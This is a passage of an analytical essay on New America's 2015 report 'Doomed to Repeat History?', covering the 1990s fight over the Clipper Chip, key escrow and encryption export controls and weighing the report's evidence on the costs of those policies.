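# New America's "Doomed to Repeat History?": the 1990s encryption controls and their use in debates on AI models

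## The report, its authors and its argument

*Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015), by Danielle Kehl, Andi Wilson and Kevin Bankston, is a history of the Crypto Wars, the 1990s dispute over whether the US government could limit strong encryption or keep access to encrypted data. Encryption scrambles a message or file so that only someone with the key, a secret value, can read it. The Clinton administration promoted the Clipper Chip, a telephone encryption chip whose keys the government would store, and limited the strength of encryption that American companies could sell abroad. By January 2000 it had dropped the chip and most of the limits. Kehl and colleagues regard both policies as mistakes and warn against repeating them. Writers on AI have since used the same history to argue about whether governments should restrict AI models, particularly their weights, the learned numbers that make up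 a trained model.

*Doomed to Repeat History?* is labelled a "Policy Paper" on New America's website and dated 17 June 2015, a day before the press release. It has 21 pages of text and 14 pages of endnotes, 195 notes in all. New America is a think tank in Washington, and all three authors worked in its Open Technology Institute (OTI), which Bankston directed. OTI did advocacy as well as research, and in the first half of 2015 it was campaigning against encryption backdoors, which are built-in ways for the government to read what a product encrypts.

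The report grew out of that campaign. In February OTI sent the UN Human Rights Council comments on encryption, and New America's *Ahead of President's Cybersecurity Summit, OTI Highlights Importance of Encryption* (2015) already has the line about heeding the Crypto Wars to avoid repeating them. On 29 April Bankston gave a House subcommittee ten reasons to reject a backdoor law. The first, in Bankston's testimony for *Encryption Technology and Possible U.S. Policy Responses* (2015), was that the country had rejected the idea two decades earlier. A footnote cited the February comments, which Kehl, Bankston and Wilson had written, for a summary of that episode. OTI sent the White House a letter against backdoors on 19 May with nearly 150 signatories, including Apple and Google, according to New America's *Massive Coalition of Security Experts, Tech Companies and Privacy Advocates Presses Obama*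 (2015). The press release for the report, New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history of the crypto wars* (2015), calls it the latest in this series of work.

The authors had reached their conclusion before they wrote the long version. That does not make the history wrong, but it affects how much space each side gets. The report includes the government's defenders, chiefly the Georgetown computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who vouched for the Clipper Chip's encryption, but gives them little room to answer the objections.

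Nine outsiders read a draft, though according to the acknowledgments the paper does not necessarily reflect their views. Several of them had taken part in the 1990s dispute. Matt Blaze found the flaw that discredited the Clipper Chip. Blaze, Hal Abelson and Steven Bellovin co-wrote a 1997 paper against key escrow, the arrangement in which a third party keeps copies of users' keys so that the government can obtain them. Alan Davidson testified to Congress against the export limits, and Lance Hoffman surveyed the foreign products that competed with American ones. Kehl and colleagues cite all of this work as evidence. In *Keys under the Doormat* (2015), a blog post from the month after the report, Bellovin recalls being one of a number of computer scientists whom the dispute drew into policy for the first time. Readers with this background are good at catching technical errors but less likely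 to object to the lesson the report draws from the dispute. Nobody from the government's side was on the list.

### What prompted it

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how widely the agency monitored electronic communications. Trust in American technology companies fell, and several began to encrypt more of their customers' data. In September 2014 Apple announced that phones running its new operating system would encrypt their contents by default, and Google announced the same for Android a few days later. Neither company would be able to unlock a customer's phone for the police.

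In *Going Dark*, a speech at the Brookings Institution on 16 October 2014, FBI director James Comey complained that investigators increasingly held a valid court order and still could not read the evidence. A 1994 law required telephone carriers to build in a capacity for wiretaps, but it did not cover most newer communication services. Apple had pointed out that police could still obtain whatever a customer backed up to the company's servers. Comey replied that backups do not hold everything, and that the people with the most to hide are the most likely to avoid them. He rejected the word "backdoor" and asked for a "front door", meaning access that companies design in from the start and that the government uses openly, under court order. He ended by calling for a regulatory or legislative fix.

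Comey also described a series of crimes, including the murder of a 12-year-old boy in Louisiana, that investigators had solved with evidence from phones. The police had got into the phone in every case, so these examples show that phone evidence is useful but not how often encryption had kept the police from obtaining it. Comey gave no figure for this and said only that the FBI was seeing "more and more" such cases.

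The two sides were still arguing a month before the report appeared. Nextgov's *FBI Director Blasts Tech Companies Fighting for Encryption* (2015) reports that Comey found the OTI letter "depressing" because it did not acknowledge that universal encryption has costs to society. Michael Rogers, the director of the NSA, had suggested a compromise in which the company would hold one key to a product and the government another. The letter's signatories argued that any deliberate weakness, whatever it was called, would also help other attackers.

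### Encryption, keys and key length

For most of the history of encryption, both parties needed the same key and had to share it safely beforehand, by courier or in person. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way to avoid this, called public-key cryptography. Each user makes a linked pair of keys, gives the public key to anyone who wants it and keeps the private key secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The British signals agency GCHQ had its own version, which its cryptographers called "non-secret encryption", according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

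Diffie and Hellman also showed how two strangers can agree on a secret over an open line. For example, they openly agree on the numbers 11 and 2. The first person picks a secret number, 3, works out 2³ = 8 and sends the 8. The second picks a secret 4, works out 2⁴ = 16, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 5. The first then works out 5³ = 125, and the second works out 8⁴ = 4,096. Both results leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, so the two share the number 4 without either having sent it. An eavesdropper who saw 11, 2, 8 and 5 could recover the secrets by trial, but no publicly known method can do so in a practical time when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

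In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT turned the idea of paired keys into a working system called RSA, which could also "sign" a message to prove who had sent it. RSA reached private individuals in 1991, when the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email and files. He argued for PGP on the grounds that anyone who intercepts an unencrypted email can read it, whereas the government once had to steam open paper letters one by one.

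How hard a key is to guess depends mainly on its length in bits. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so every added bit doubles the number of keys that an attacker must try. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, about 72 quadrillion, which is 65,536 times as many. Kehl and colleagues note that in the mid-1990s, graduate students could guess a 40-bit key in eight to ten days. At the eight-day pace, the same computers would have needed about 1,400 years for a 56-bit key. Better equipment can close such a gap quickly. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke 56-bit encryption in under three days.

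These figures hold for symmetric encryption, in which the same key locks and unlocks. RSA keys have to be much longer, because an attacker does not try them one by one but factors a large number, which is far quicker. A 512-bit RSA key was weak by 2015, when strong ones had 2,048 or 4,096 bits. (One endnote has the security of both kinds of key growing exponentially with length. That is right for symmetric keys and too generous to RSA.)

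The government used key length to decide which encryption products could leave the country. An export control requires a government licence before a listed product, software or technology may go to foreigners. The encryption controls covered programs and source code as well as machines, and posting software on the internet could count as an export.

### The NSA and civilian research before 1993

Kehl and colleagues date the start of the Crypto Wars proper to 1993, with the Clipper Chip, but trace the conflict back to the 1970s. They write that intelligence and military officials saw civilian cryptography as a threat and acted to discourage or halt research on it. The details are mostly in the endnotes. The National Science Foundation, which paid for much academic work in the field, sent research proposals on encryption to the NSA, and the NSA consistently opposed publication.

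Henry Corrigan-Gibbs gives a fuller account in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), one of the report's sources. In 1977, an NSA employee named J. A. Meyer warned the engineering society that published Hellman's papers that articles on cryptography might break the arms-export rules. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but told Hellman that the university could not pay a fine or go to jail on a professor's behalf. That October, Hellman gave the talks in place of two graduate students, who stood silently on stage, and no prosecution followed. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought a law to restrict such research. When that failed, he settled for a voluntary system, lasting about a decade, in which researchers showed the agency their papers before publication.

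The NSA had more success with technical standards. Declassified documents show that it pressed IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard, the cipher that banks came to use, from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. The agency seems to have had less control over research funding. It reviewed and approved the grant from which Rivest developed RSA; according to an internal history, the proposal was too vague for anyone to have spotted the danger. When Adleman applied for a civilian grant in 1979, the NSA offered to fund the work instead. Adleman protested, fearing that the results would be classified, and eventually got the civilian grant. Funders seldom explain refusals, so nobody can say how many other proposals the reviews blocked.

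Inman later had second thoughts. Few buyers outside governments wanted encryption at first, so less foreign traffic became unreadable than the agency had feared. Inman told Stanford Magazine that the better question would have been how quickly researchers could supply systems to protect companies' secrets. Kehl and colleagues quote Inman's original worry in an endnote but leave out the change of mind, which would have helped their argument. However, if the damage was small because demand was low, it is weak evidence of what happens once everybody wants encryption.

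By the early 1990s, demand was emerging. In January 1991, Senator Joe Biden added a statement to an anti-terrorism bill that communications companies should ensure the government could get the readable text of messages when the law allowed it. Civil-liberties groups protested, and Biden withdrew the bill. In 1992, the NSA began to discuss a permanent solution, and the Clipper Chip followed a year later.

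### The argument

Kehl and colleagues draw four linked claims from this history. First, the Clipper Chip and the export controls harmed security, civil liberties and American business. Second, these measures did not stop strong encryption from spreading, since buyers abroad could get it from suppliers outside American control. Third, a broad coalition of companies, engineers, civil-liberties groups and politicians of both parties pressed the government until it gave way. Fourth, later events proved the coalition right.

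The second claim matters a great deal because, if the controls had worked, one would have to weigh the harm they did against the intelligence and criminal evidence they saved. But "Doomed to Repeat History?" describes the aim of the export controls as to "delay" the spread of strong encryption abroad. Foreign products on sale at the end of the decade are good evidence that the controls had not stopped the spread, but much weaker evidence that they had not slowed it. The coalition's victory shows that the controls had become politically untenable, which is why the argument also needs the last claim.

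They defend it in Part IV, under the title "How the Crypto Warriors Were Proven Right", with four developments since the 1990s:

- The internet economy grew enormously, on the back of secure online transactions.
- Strong encryption became basic to the security of the internet.
- It became a tool for protecting privacy and free expression, one that the US government itself paid to spread abroad.
- The coalition's methods became a model for later campaigns, such as the one that stopped two online-piracy bills in 2012.

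The last item is about tactics and would hold even if the policy had been wrong.

"Doomed to Repeat History?" concludes that "nothing has changed since the 1990s" that would cast doubt on the conclusions reached then. But Comey had complained of a change, which was that phones now came with encryption switched on, for careless criminals as well as careful ones. Kehl and colleagues treat his complaint as a revival of an old argument and do not ask whether default encryption alters the balance.

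### Reception in 2015

The report came out at a favourable time. The House of Representatives had just voted by a wide margin to deny funds for any attempt to make companies weaken their products, and the UN's special rapporteur on free expression had presented a study in favour of encryption the day before the press release. Inside Sources and Route Fifty both covered the report without testing its evidence. Inside Sources, a news site, described it as part of a effort by OTI and other groups to push back against the FBI. Route Fifty's *Lessons from the 'Crypto Wars'* gave government readers a neutral summary.

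Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who had signed the 1997 paper against key escrow, recommended the report in *History of the First Crypto War* (2015). He expected the second war to be "harder and nastier" and was less optimistic that strong cryptography would win in the short term. Some readers disputed in the comments that the first war had ended in victory. They thought the Snowden documents showed that the NSA had secretly weakened products after losing the public argument. Kehl and colleagues mention the NSA's efforts to thwart internet security as a threat to the settlement of 1999, but these readers took those efforts as a sign that there had never been a settlement.

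The dispute continued in July 2015. On 8 July Sally Yates, the deputy attorney general, and Comey put the administration's case to the Senate Judiciary Committee in *Going Dark* (2015). The same month, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues' *Keys Under Doormats*, a new technical paper, argued against government access. Four of the report's draft readers (Abelson, Bellovin, Blaze and Daniel Weitzner) wrote it with Diffie, Rivest, Schneier and others.

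## The two controls: how they worked and how they ended

### How the Clipper Chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into a telephone and encrypted calls with the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. As Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), the NSA hurriedly designed a substitute that the police could decrypt. AT&T, where Blaze then worked, adopted it and recalled the original devices, and the government agreed to buy a large number of the new ones. The White House announced the substitute, the Clipper Chip, on 16 April 1993. The idea behind it was older. In written answers to a Senate subcommittee (1994), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for federal agencies, said that the concept came from the NSA and had taken about five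 years to develop.

The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a session key, which was used only for that call. Each chip then sent a Law Enforcement Access Field, a short block of data with the chip's serial number and a copy of the session key. The chip encrypted this copy with its own permanent key, then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it received a valid field.

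Investigators with a wiretap order had to record the field along with the call. They used the family key to read the chip's serial number, which they sent to the two escrow agencies, NIST and the Treasury Department. Each agency stored one 80-bit component of every chip's permanent key, so a dishonest official at one agency could not decrypt anything alone. The agencies released their components on proof of lawful authority. Together, the components gave the permanent key, which decrypted the session key, which decrypted the call.

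The protection was weaker once the agencies had released a chip's key, because the key opened every call the chip had ever made or would make. In *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), the notice that made Clipper a federal standard, NIST conceded that the first chips had no technical limit on this. NIST relied on administrative procedures instead.

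Skipjack had to stay secret because anyone who knew it could build compatible phones without a working access field. The government was therefore asking people to trust a cipher they could not inspect, so it invited five outside experts to review it. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) found no significant risk that anyone would break the cipher. They estimated that it would be 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993.

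The panel's arithmetic is right. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, which gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, times as many keys. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, each halving offsets one extra bit, and 24 halvings take 36 years. The panel inferred that Skipjack would be safe for 30 to 40 years because nobody had shown they could break DES. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) broke DES five years later. Even so, a machine that needed two or three days to break DES would have needed more than 100,000 years to break Skipjack at the same speed.

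The panel's narrow scope turned out to matter more. Its members met for two three-day sessions, had no time for a review on the NSA's scale, and mostly examined how the agency had tested its own cipher. They left the rest of the system, including the access field, for a later report.

The government planned to spread Clipper by buying it, and no law required anyone to use it. Once the chip was a federal standard, agencies could require it in their contracts. NIST (1994) explained in a press release that without the standard, agencies would have had to waive the requirement to use DES. Officials hoped that large federal orders would lead the rest of the market to adopt the chip. NIST expected the escrow system to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

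### Why Clipper failed

NIST asked for public comments in July 1993 and received 320. Kehl and colleagues report that only two were positive. According to NIST, 276 came from individuals, 22 from industry organisations and 22 from government bodies. The lack of positive comments reflects a campaign by EFF more than public opinion. EFF had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments, and over 80 per cent of the responses from industry and individuals repeated its points. Still, nearly all the industry organisations, including several large ones, were also opposed.

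Kehl and colleagues' other figure comes from a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans in March 1994, in which 80 per cent opposed the chip. Interviewers described the chip before asking about it, and their wording probably affected the answers a good deal. Two-thirds said that private phone calls mattered more than preserving the police's ability to wiretap.

Many commenters feared that a voluntary chip would lead to a ban on all other encryption. NIST said much of the criticism came from people who misunderstood or did not believe its assurance that the standard was voluntary, and the administration promised not to propose new limits on encryption. But the fear had some basis. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study from Royal Holloway, quotes a classified 1992 FBI report that argued for prohibiting encryption the police could not read. A ban would also have answered the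 most obvious objection to Clipper, which Senator Patrick Leahy raised at a hearing in May 1994, that sophisticated criminals would be unlikely to use the one code to which the government held the keys.

Blaze's finding became public a month later. He had obtained a newer device in the same family from the NSA, with permission to publish what he found. He showed that a user could have Skipjack's full protection, and talk to other Clipper users, while sending an access field that was useless to the government. Kehl and colleagues date the disclosure to May 1994 in their summary and to June in their main text. Both dates have a basis, since Blaze wrote the paper in April and somebody leaked it in May to the *New York Times*, which ran the story on its front page on 2 June.

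Kehl and colleagues call this a serious flaw in the chip's security and the "final death blow". Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel at the time, objects in a passage quoted in *A history of backdoors* (2015) that nothing in Blaze's paper called into question the security the chip gave its users. Baker is right, because Blaze had defeated the government's access without compromising the callers' privacy. But the chip existed to provide that access, and there was little reason left to adopt a scheme that careful criminals could opt out of.

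Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw, because a database of everyone's keys was too attractive a target and because Clipper required costly hardware just as software encryption was becoming nearly free. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the chip. An analyst quoted in the *Wall Street Journal* called Clipper dead in January 1995, while Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* dates the end of the programme to 1996.

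### Commercial key escrow

The administration continued to pursue escrow, but without a special chip. NIST had already invited software companies in August 1993 to help develop this approach. Under the new plan, companies could choose their own ciphers, with keys of up to 64 bits, and private agents certified by the government would hold copies of the keys. In return, the government would relax export controls for participating products. Opponents called the successive versions Clipper II and Clipper III. By the summer of 1996, supporters preferred to call the plan "key recovery" and presented it as a service to customers who might lose their keys.

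On 1 October 1996 Vice President Al Gore made the most tempting offer. For two years, firms could export 56-bit products after a single government review if they committed to building key recovery into later ones. Licences ran for six months, and a firm that made no progress could lose its licence. Many companies went along, at least formally. Jarvis and Martin describe a "key-recovery alliance" that eleven firms, including Apple, IBM and RSA, founded that month and that grew to more than fifty. Kehl and colleagues leave out the alliance, which complicates their picture of an industry united against escrow. It is unclear how sincere the members were, since Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA, attacked key recovery in the *New York Times* within a year of joining.

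Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, goes further and says that industry leaders supported Clipper itself while academics opposed it. That fits AT&T, but 26 large computer companies had criticised the chip through their trade association in May 1993. AT&T was one of them, so it was selling the product while objecting to the policy.

The administration did not persuade the experts and allies it needed. In 1996 a National Research Council study requested by Congress recommended that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States. Kehl and colleagues quote this at length and call the conclusions overwhelmingly pro-encryption, but they do not mention that the council also wanted export controls "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and security experts judged that a key recovery system on the scale the police wanted would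 be less secure and more expensive for everybody, and that nobody yet knew how to build one safely. They reissued their paper as *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998).

Key recovery also needed other countries to join, because otherwise foreign customers would buy elsewhere. At the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, France backed the American proposal, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it. The OECD's guidelines of March 1997 did not endorse it, and the European Commission rejected it that October.

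### The export controls

Until 1996 encryption was on the US Munitions List, along with rocket launchers, so anyone exporting an encryption product needed a licence from the State Department. The department generally refused licences for keys longer than 40 bits, although it made exceptions for banking and for products that only verified identity. It often refused licences for DES, which used 56-bit keys, according to A. Michael Froomkin's law article *It Came From Planet Clipper*. The controls applied only to encryption tools, so Americans could still send encrypted messages abroad freely.

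The export controls also applied to free encryption tools. Posting a program online counted as an export, so a programmer who wanted to give one away needed an arms licence.

Companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Lotus responded with separate versions for foreign buyers. They either removed the encryption or weakened it to the level the government allowed, known as export-grade encryption. In 1997 a Berkeley graduate student used a network of computers to break a 40-bit key in under four hours.

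No rule limited the strength of encryption inside the United States, but the export limit weakened products there too. Many firms could not justify the expense of developing and maintaining two versions of a program, so they sold the weak version everywhere. The licensing process also gave the government informal influence over design, because firms that hoped to export had a reason to pick ciphers that officials had approved before. Kehl and colleagues raise the cynical possibility, without giving an example, that officials favoured ciphers they already knew how to break.

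### Is code speech?

The controls on source code, the human-readable text of a program, raised a constitutional problem. By 1980, according to Foley, the Justice Department had concluded that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications. The First Amendment sets especially strict limits on "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Three men sued over whether the amendment protected encryption code, and a fourth was nearly prosecuted.

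The fourth was Philip Zimmermann, whose program PGP had spread abroad soon after its release. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, and the government dropped it in 1996 without charges. Kehl and colleagues attribute this to insufficient evidence, whereas Jarvis and Martin write that prosecutors gave no reason. No court ruled on whether he had broken the law.

In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which has source code in the back. The State Department allowed the book but not a floppy disk with the same code. Karn sued, and in March 1996 Judge Charles Richey in Washington dismissed the case, calling the export of the disk a "political question" for Congress and the president. After the Commerce Department took over the rules later that year, Karn applied again, and the department refused him in November 1997.

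Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had noticed that the rules allowed the export of hash functions, which compute a short fingerprint of a file, but not of encryption. He wrote a small program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into an encryption program. The government would not let him publish it freely, and he sued in 1995 with EFF's support. Judge Marilyn Patel in California held in April 1996 that source code is speech. She later struck down the licensing rules as applied to source code because they set no deadline for a decision and gave no right to court review. When the government moved encryption to a new set of rules, she found those unconstitutional too. A federal appeals court agreed with her in May 1999, but withdrew its decision that September to rehear the case before more judges.

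The third plaintiff, Peter Junger, taught law in Ohio and wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It did not decide whether the controls violated the First Amendment. The government had by then rewritten the controls, so the court sent the case back to the lower court.

The courts came to accept that source code can be speech, but the government can regulate speech if it has a strong enough reason. No final ruling settled the main issue of whether it had one here. The cases also barely addressed the compiled program that a computer actually runs. John Gilmore, a founder of EFF, had described the difficulty in 1994 as a continuum that runs from a book about cryptography, through source code on paper and on disk, to a machine that only encrypts. At some point along it, people go from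 having full rights to having none. Gilmore thought the government gained from keeping that point unclear, because people who did have the right to export were afraid to use it.

### How the limits came off

Executive Order 13026, of 15 November 1996, moved non-military encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with possible military uses. This changed which agency was in charge more than what firms could sell. Exporters still needed licences, and violations could bring ten years in prison. Kehl and colleagues write that the new category allowed the distribution of software with keys of less than 64 bits. That is hard to reconcile with Gore's offer six weeks earlier, which allowed even 56-bit exports only if firms promised key recovery.

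In September 1998, the administration let firms export 56-bit products without a licence and stopped asking them for recovery plans. The concession was worth less than it looked, because EFF had broken 56-bit DES two months earlier. Online commerce had already moved to 128 bits. In August 1999, an official advisory committee recommended 128 bits as the new limit for mass-market products.

On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would drop the key-length limits on retail products altogether. The Commerce Department's rules, issued in January 2000, let firms sell encryption of any strength to individuals, companies and other non-government customers. They also exempted publicly available source code, which removed most of what Bernstein and Junger had sued over.

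The government no longer limited the strength of ordinary commercial encryption, but it kept the power to control encryption exports. Exports to countries under US sanctions were still banned, and sales to foreign governments and armed forces were still controlled. Companies also still had to submit most products for a technical review before exporting them.

### Why the government gave way

Kehl and colleagues credit the coalition and document its breadth well. Its members gathered more than 50,000 signatures on a petition against Clipper, a very large number for the internet of 1994, and 258 of the 435 members of the House sponsored a bill to lift most export limits, though it never passed. But the breadth of the opposition does not show which opponents influenced the outcome.

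Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people who had been involved, including former officials, lobbyists and campaigners. They conclude that key escrow failed because industry warned that foreigners would not buy American products to which the US government could get the keys, and that American technology companies would lose their global growth. In their view, the lawsuits, the technical criticism and the deadlock in Congress mattered much less. Their strongest evidence comes from Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption. He called industry the biggest factor and said the court cases never came up in the briefs sent to the president. Dorothy Denning, who had defended Clipper in public, also thought industry had perhaps played the largest part. Only Richard George of the NSA disagreed. He did not see industry as a big influence and said that the court rulings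 and public anger over privacy brought the policy down.

The evidence from interviews is thin, since Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people and only eleven agreed. None was an FBI official, and they were recalling events more than twenty years old in which many had a reputation at stake. The comments on Clipper also suggest that the argument about foreign markets took time to become dominant. Only eight of the 22 industry organisations that wrote to NIST in 1993 raised it, while 15 objected to the secret cipher. But McConnell was in a position to know what officials discussed, and his account fits the timing. Key escrow lasted three years after Blaze's paper and faded soon after the OECD and the European Commission rejected it.

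The two explanations overlap more than they conflict. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that privacy groups could not have won alone but were formidable together with Silicon Valley. Microsoft backed some of those civil-liberties groups, and industry funded the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had convened the 1997 experts' study. Kehl and colleagues are probably right about who defeated key escrow, and Jarvis and Martin are probably right about which of the opponents' arguments worked.

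Baker said that nobody had looked closely at industry's forecast. He thought that foreign customers might have accepted escrow if their own governments had held the keys. Jim Dempsey, who worked for the Center for Democracy and Technology, recalled that the forecast became almost impossible to counter "whether that argument was true or not". If officials gave in to a prediction they had not tested, that is weak evidence that the controls were as costly as industry claimed.

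The export decision of 1999 is harder to explain because Jarvis and Martin stop at the end of 1997, when they consider key escrow to have ended. The government kept asking exporters for recovery plans until September 1998. Representative Bob Goodlatte credited the 258 sponsors of the House bill, which he had written himself. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, gave a less public reason. If foreigners were going to buy strong encryption anyway, the government preferred them to buy American products rather than Israeli or Russian ones it knew nothing about.

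Some of Schneier's readers believed that the NSA had turned to secret methods to get access to encrypted communications after losing the public argument, and Jarvis and Martin also think this possible. They cite a 2010 British intelligence document, leaked by Snowden, which describes an aggressive NSA effort over the previous decade to break the encryption used on the internet. The dates fit, but Jarvis and Martin have no direct evidence that the NSA made such a decision.

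## The costs the report describes and the evidence for them

### Lost sales

Baker's complaint that nobody had looked closely at industry's forecast could also apply to "Doomed to Repeat History?". Kehl and colleagues write that "the economic stakes were clear" and rely mainly on an April 1998 projection by the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank. The institute estimated that the export controls would cost the United States between $35 billion and $95 billion over the next five years.

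A press summary in Metzger (1998), *Edupage, 21 May 1998*, puts lost sales of encryption at $9 billion of that sum. The other three-quarters to nine-tenths comes from slower growth in industries that depend on encryption, savings that companies would miss by staying off the internet, and spillovers into the rest of the economy. These are much harder for ESI to estimate. For example, ESI counted the cost to companies that avoided cheaper networks because they worried about security, according to Gillogly (1998), *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*. But American companies could legally buy encryption of any strength at home, so ESI had to judge how much of this caution came from the controls.

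Nobody can check the projection against events, because the government dropped most of the limits in January 2000. *Three Simple Steps Toward a Sound Encryption Policy*, a briefing by the campaign group FreedomWorks, gives ESI's figure for 1999 alone as $2.8 billion to $9.8 billion. If that figure uses the same measure, and losses in 1998 were no higher, about four-fifths of the projected losses were for 2000 to 2002, when most of the limits were gone. *Economic Risks*, a Stanford University student project page, nevertheless presents the figures as evidence of "real measurable economic effects".

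Other estimates from the time differ widely. An earlier study, sponsored by thirteen large technology companies including IBM and AT&T, forecast that American firms would lose $60 billion of computer sales in 2000 alone, or 30 per cent of the expected total, according to a newspaper brief, *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (DRG, 1996). ESI's lead author called its study the first systematic calculation from outside the industry, but that leaves open who funded it. ESI's figures for key escrow look high compared with those of the Congressional Budget Office, which had put the cost of compulsory escrow to consumers at $200 million to $2 billion a year. Escrow would raise ESI's upper estimate from $96 billion to $140 billion, or by almost $9 billion a year, according to a news item, *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh, 1998).

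Lost sales also overstate the loss to the country. Elwell (2000), an economist at the Congressional Research Service, explains in *Export Controls* that a firm that cannot export a product can put its engineers and money into other work, so the economy loses only the difference in value. Elwell compared export controls with other trade restrictions and guessed that the economy's loss was between 5 and 35 per cent of lost sales. At those rates, ESI's $9 billion of lost encryption sales would have cost the economy roughly $0.5 billion to $3 billion over five years.

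Elwell estimated that all American export controls, on everything from machine tools to supercomputers, most likely cost $2 billion to $4 billion a year. ESI's figure for encryption alone works out to $7 billion to $19 billion a year. The two are not fully comparable, since Elwell counted only the direct loss from reduced trade. He accepted that controls might also slow long-run growth, because firms at the technological frontier need worldwide sales to pay for their research, but he considered that effect far more uncertain.

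A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA is better evidence of harm, because the NSA had no reason to exaggerate it. Kehl and colleagues quote its prediction that some firms' exports could grow "by orders of magnitude" if they could sell stronger encryption. They leave out findings less helpful to their case, which Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) quote from the press release in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. American software still dominated world markets, and every major producer of commercial encryption controlled its exports to some extent. Foreign products did gain an advantage from labels that advertised stronger encryption, sometimes falsely, because customers had no way to test the claim. According to the study, the controls might also have discouraged American firms from improving their security features.

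The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) was similarly cautious about the cost, which the council thought hard to estimate with any confidence. It suggested only that the affected market was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year and would grow. The council was more concerned about the future and warned, as Tech Monitor reported, that foreign competitors would step in wherever American vendors could not meet demand. It wanted firms to be able to export 56-bit DES easily, with the limit rising as technology improved.

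There is at least one good example of such a competitor, the German company Brokat. A working group of the government's advisory committee on encryption exports described it in September 1998, when it was little more than four years old. Brokat offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and it won half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in a tenth or less of its revenue, so American companies had lost the sale of a whole banking system over one component. The working group feared that the United States would lose its lead in electronic commerce generally. That did not happen, though the government lifted the limits little more than a year later.

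### The internet economy

Kehl and colleagues write that the outcome of the Crypto Wars played "a significant role in jumpstarting" the internet economy. Their examples are Amazon, eBay and PayPal, which all needed customers to trust online payments. But Amazon started in 1994, eBay in 1995 and PayPal in 1998, all before the White House announced the end of the key-length limits in September 1999.

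Kehl and colleagues avoid the difficulty by counting from the failure of the Clipper Chip in 1994. But Clipper was voluntary and designed first for telephones, and its failure did not change what encryption an online shop could use. American shops could already offer American customers strong encryption.

The sales figures do not show a jump in 2000 either. *Encryption, Trust, and the Online Economy* (Hagemann and Hampson 2015) puts online sales in 1994 at $100 million. Kehl and colleagues give census figures of about $28 billion for 2000 and $143 billion for 2009. Online sales therefore grew about 280-fold in the six years when the controls were mostly in force and fivefold in the nine years after. New industries usually grow fastest at the start, so this does not mean that the controls were harmless, but the figures offer little evidence that lifting them started the growth in online sales.

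Hagemann and Hampson, who also opposed weakening encryption, tried to measure its economic value through online banking, retail, security spending, research and consumer benefits. They concluded that nobody could say precisely how much of the growth came from encryption. Leech, Ferris and Scott later used a survey to estimate the benefits between 1996 and 2017 of the Advanced Encryption Standard, the cipher that replaced DES. Even a perfect estimate of encryption's value would not give the cost of the controls, which depends on how much less encryption people used because of them.

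The defeat of key escrow may have mattered more to the internet economy than the end of the export controls. The experts who studied key recovery in 1997 warned that people and companies would be reluctant to move private business online without an infrastructure they trusted. This is plausible, but no country tested it.

### Weakened security

The same experts explained why key recovery would make systems less secure even if everyone who ran it was honest. It creates a second route to the readable text, which the user does not control, and it gathers keys in places worth attacking. It also conflicts with forward secrecy, in which two computers agree on a key for one conversation and then destroy it, so that a thief who breaks in later cannot read conversations the thief recorded earlier. Key recovery requires somebody to keep the key or a means of rebuilding it.

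The other problem was scale, because a national system would have had to work across a vast number of products, users, key holders and police forces. The experts were making a prediction about a system that nobody built, so there is no record of break-ins to confirm it. But the flaw that Blaze found in Clipper, which the NSA had designed, supports their point that such systems are hard to design.

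Direct evidence that the export controls caused harm appeared only months before the report. Programs that used export-grade encryption in the 1990s had to agree on which kind of encryption to use, so a browser would list the kinds it supported, including the weak export-grade ones, and the server would choose. Many servers still supported the weak kinds in 2015, long after anyone had a reason to ask for them.

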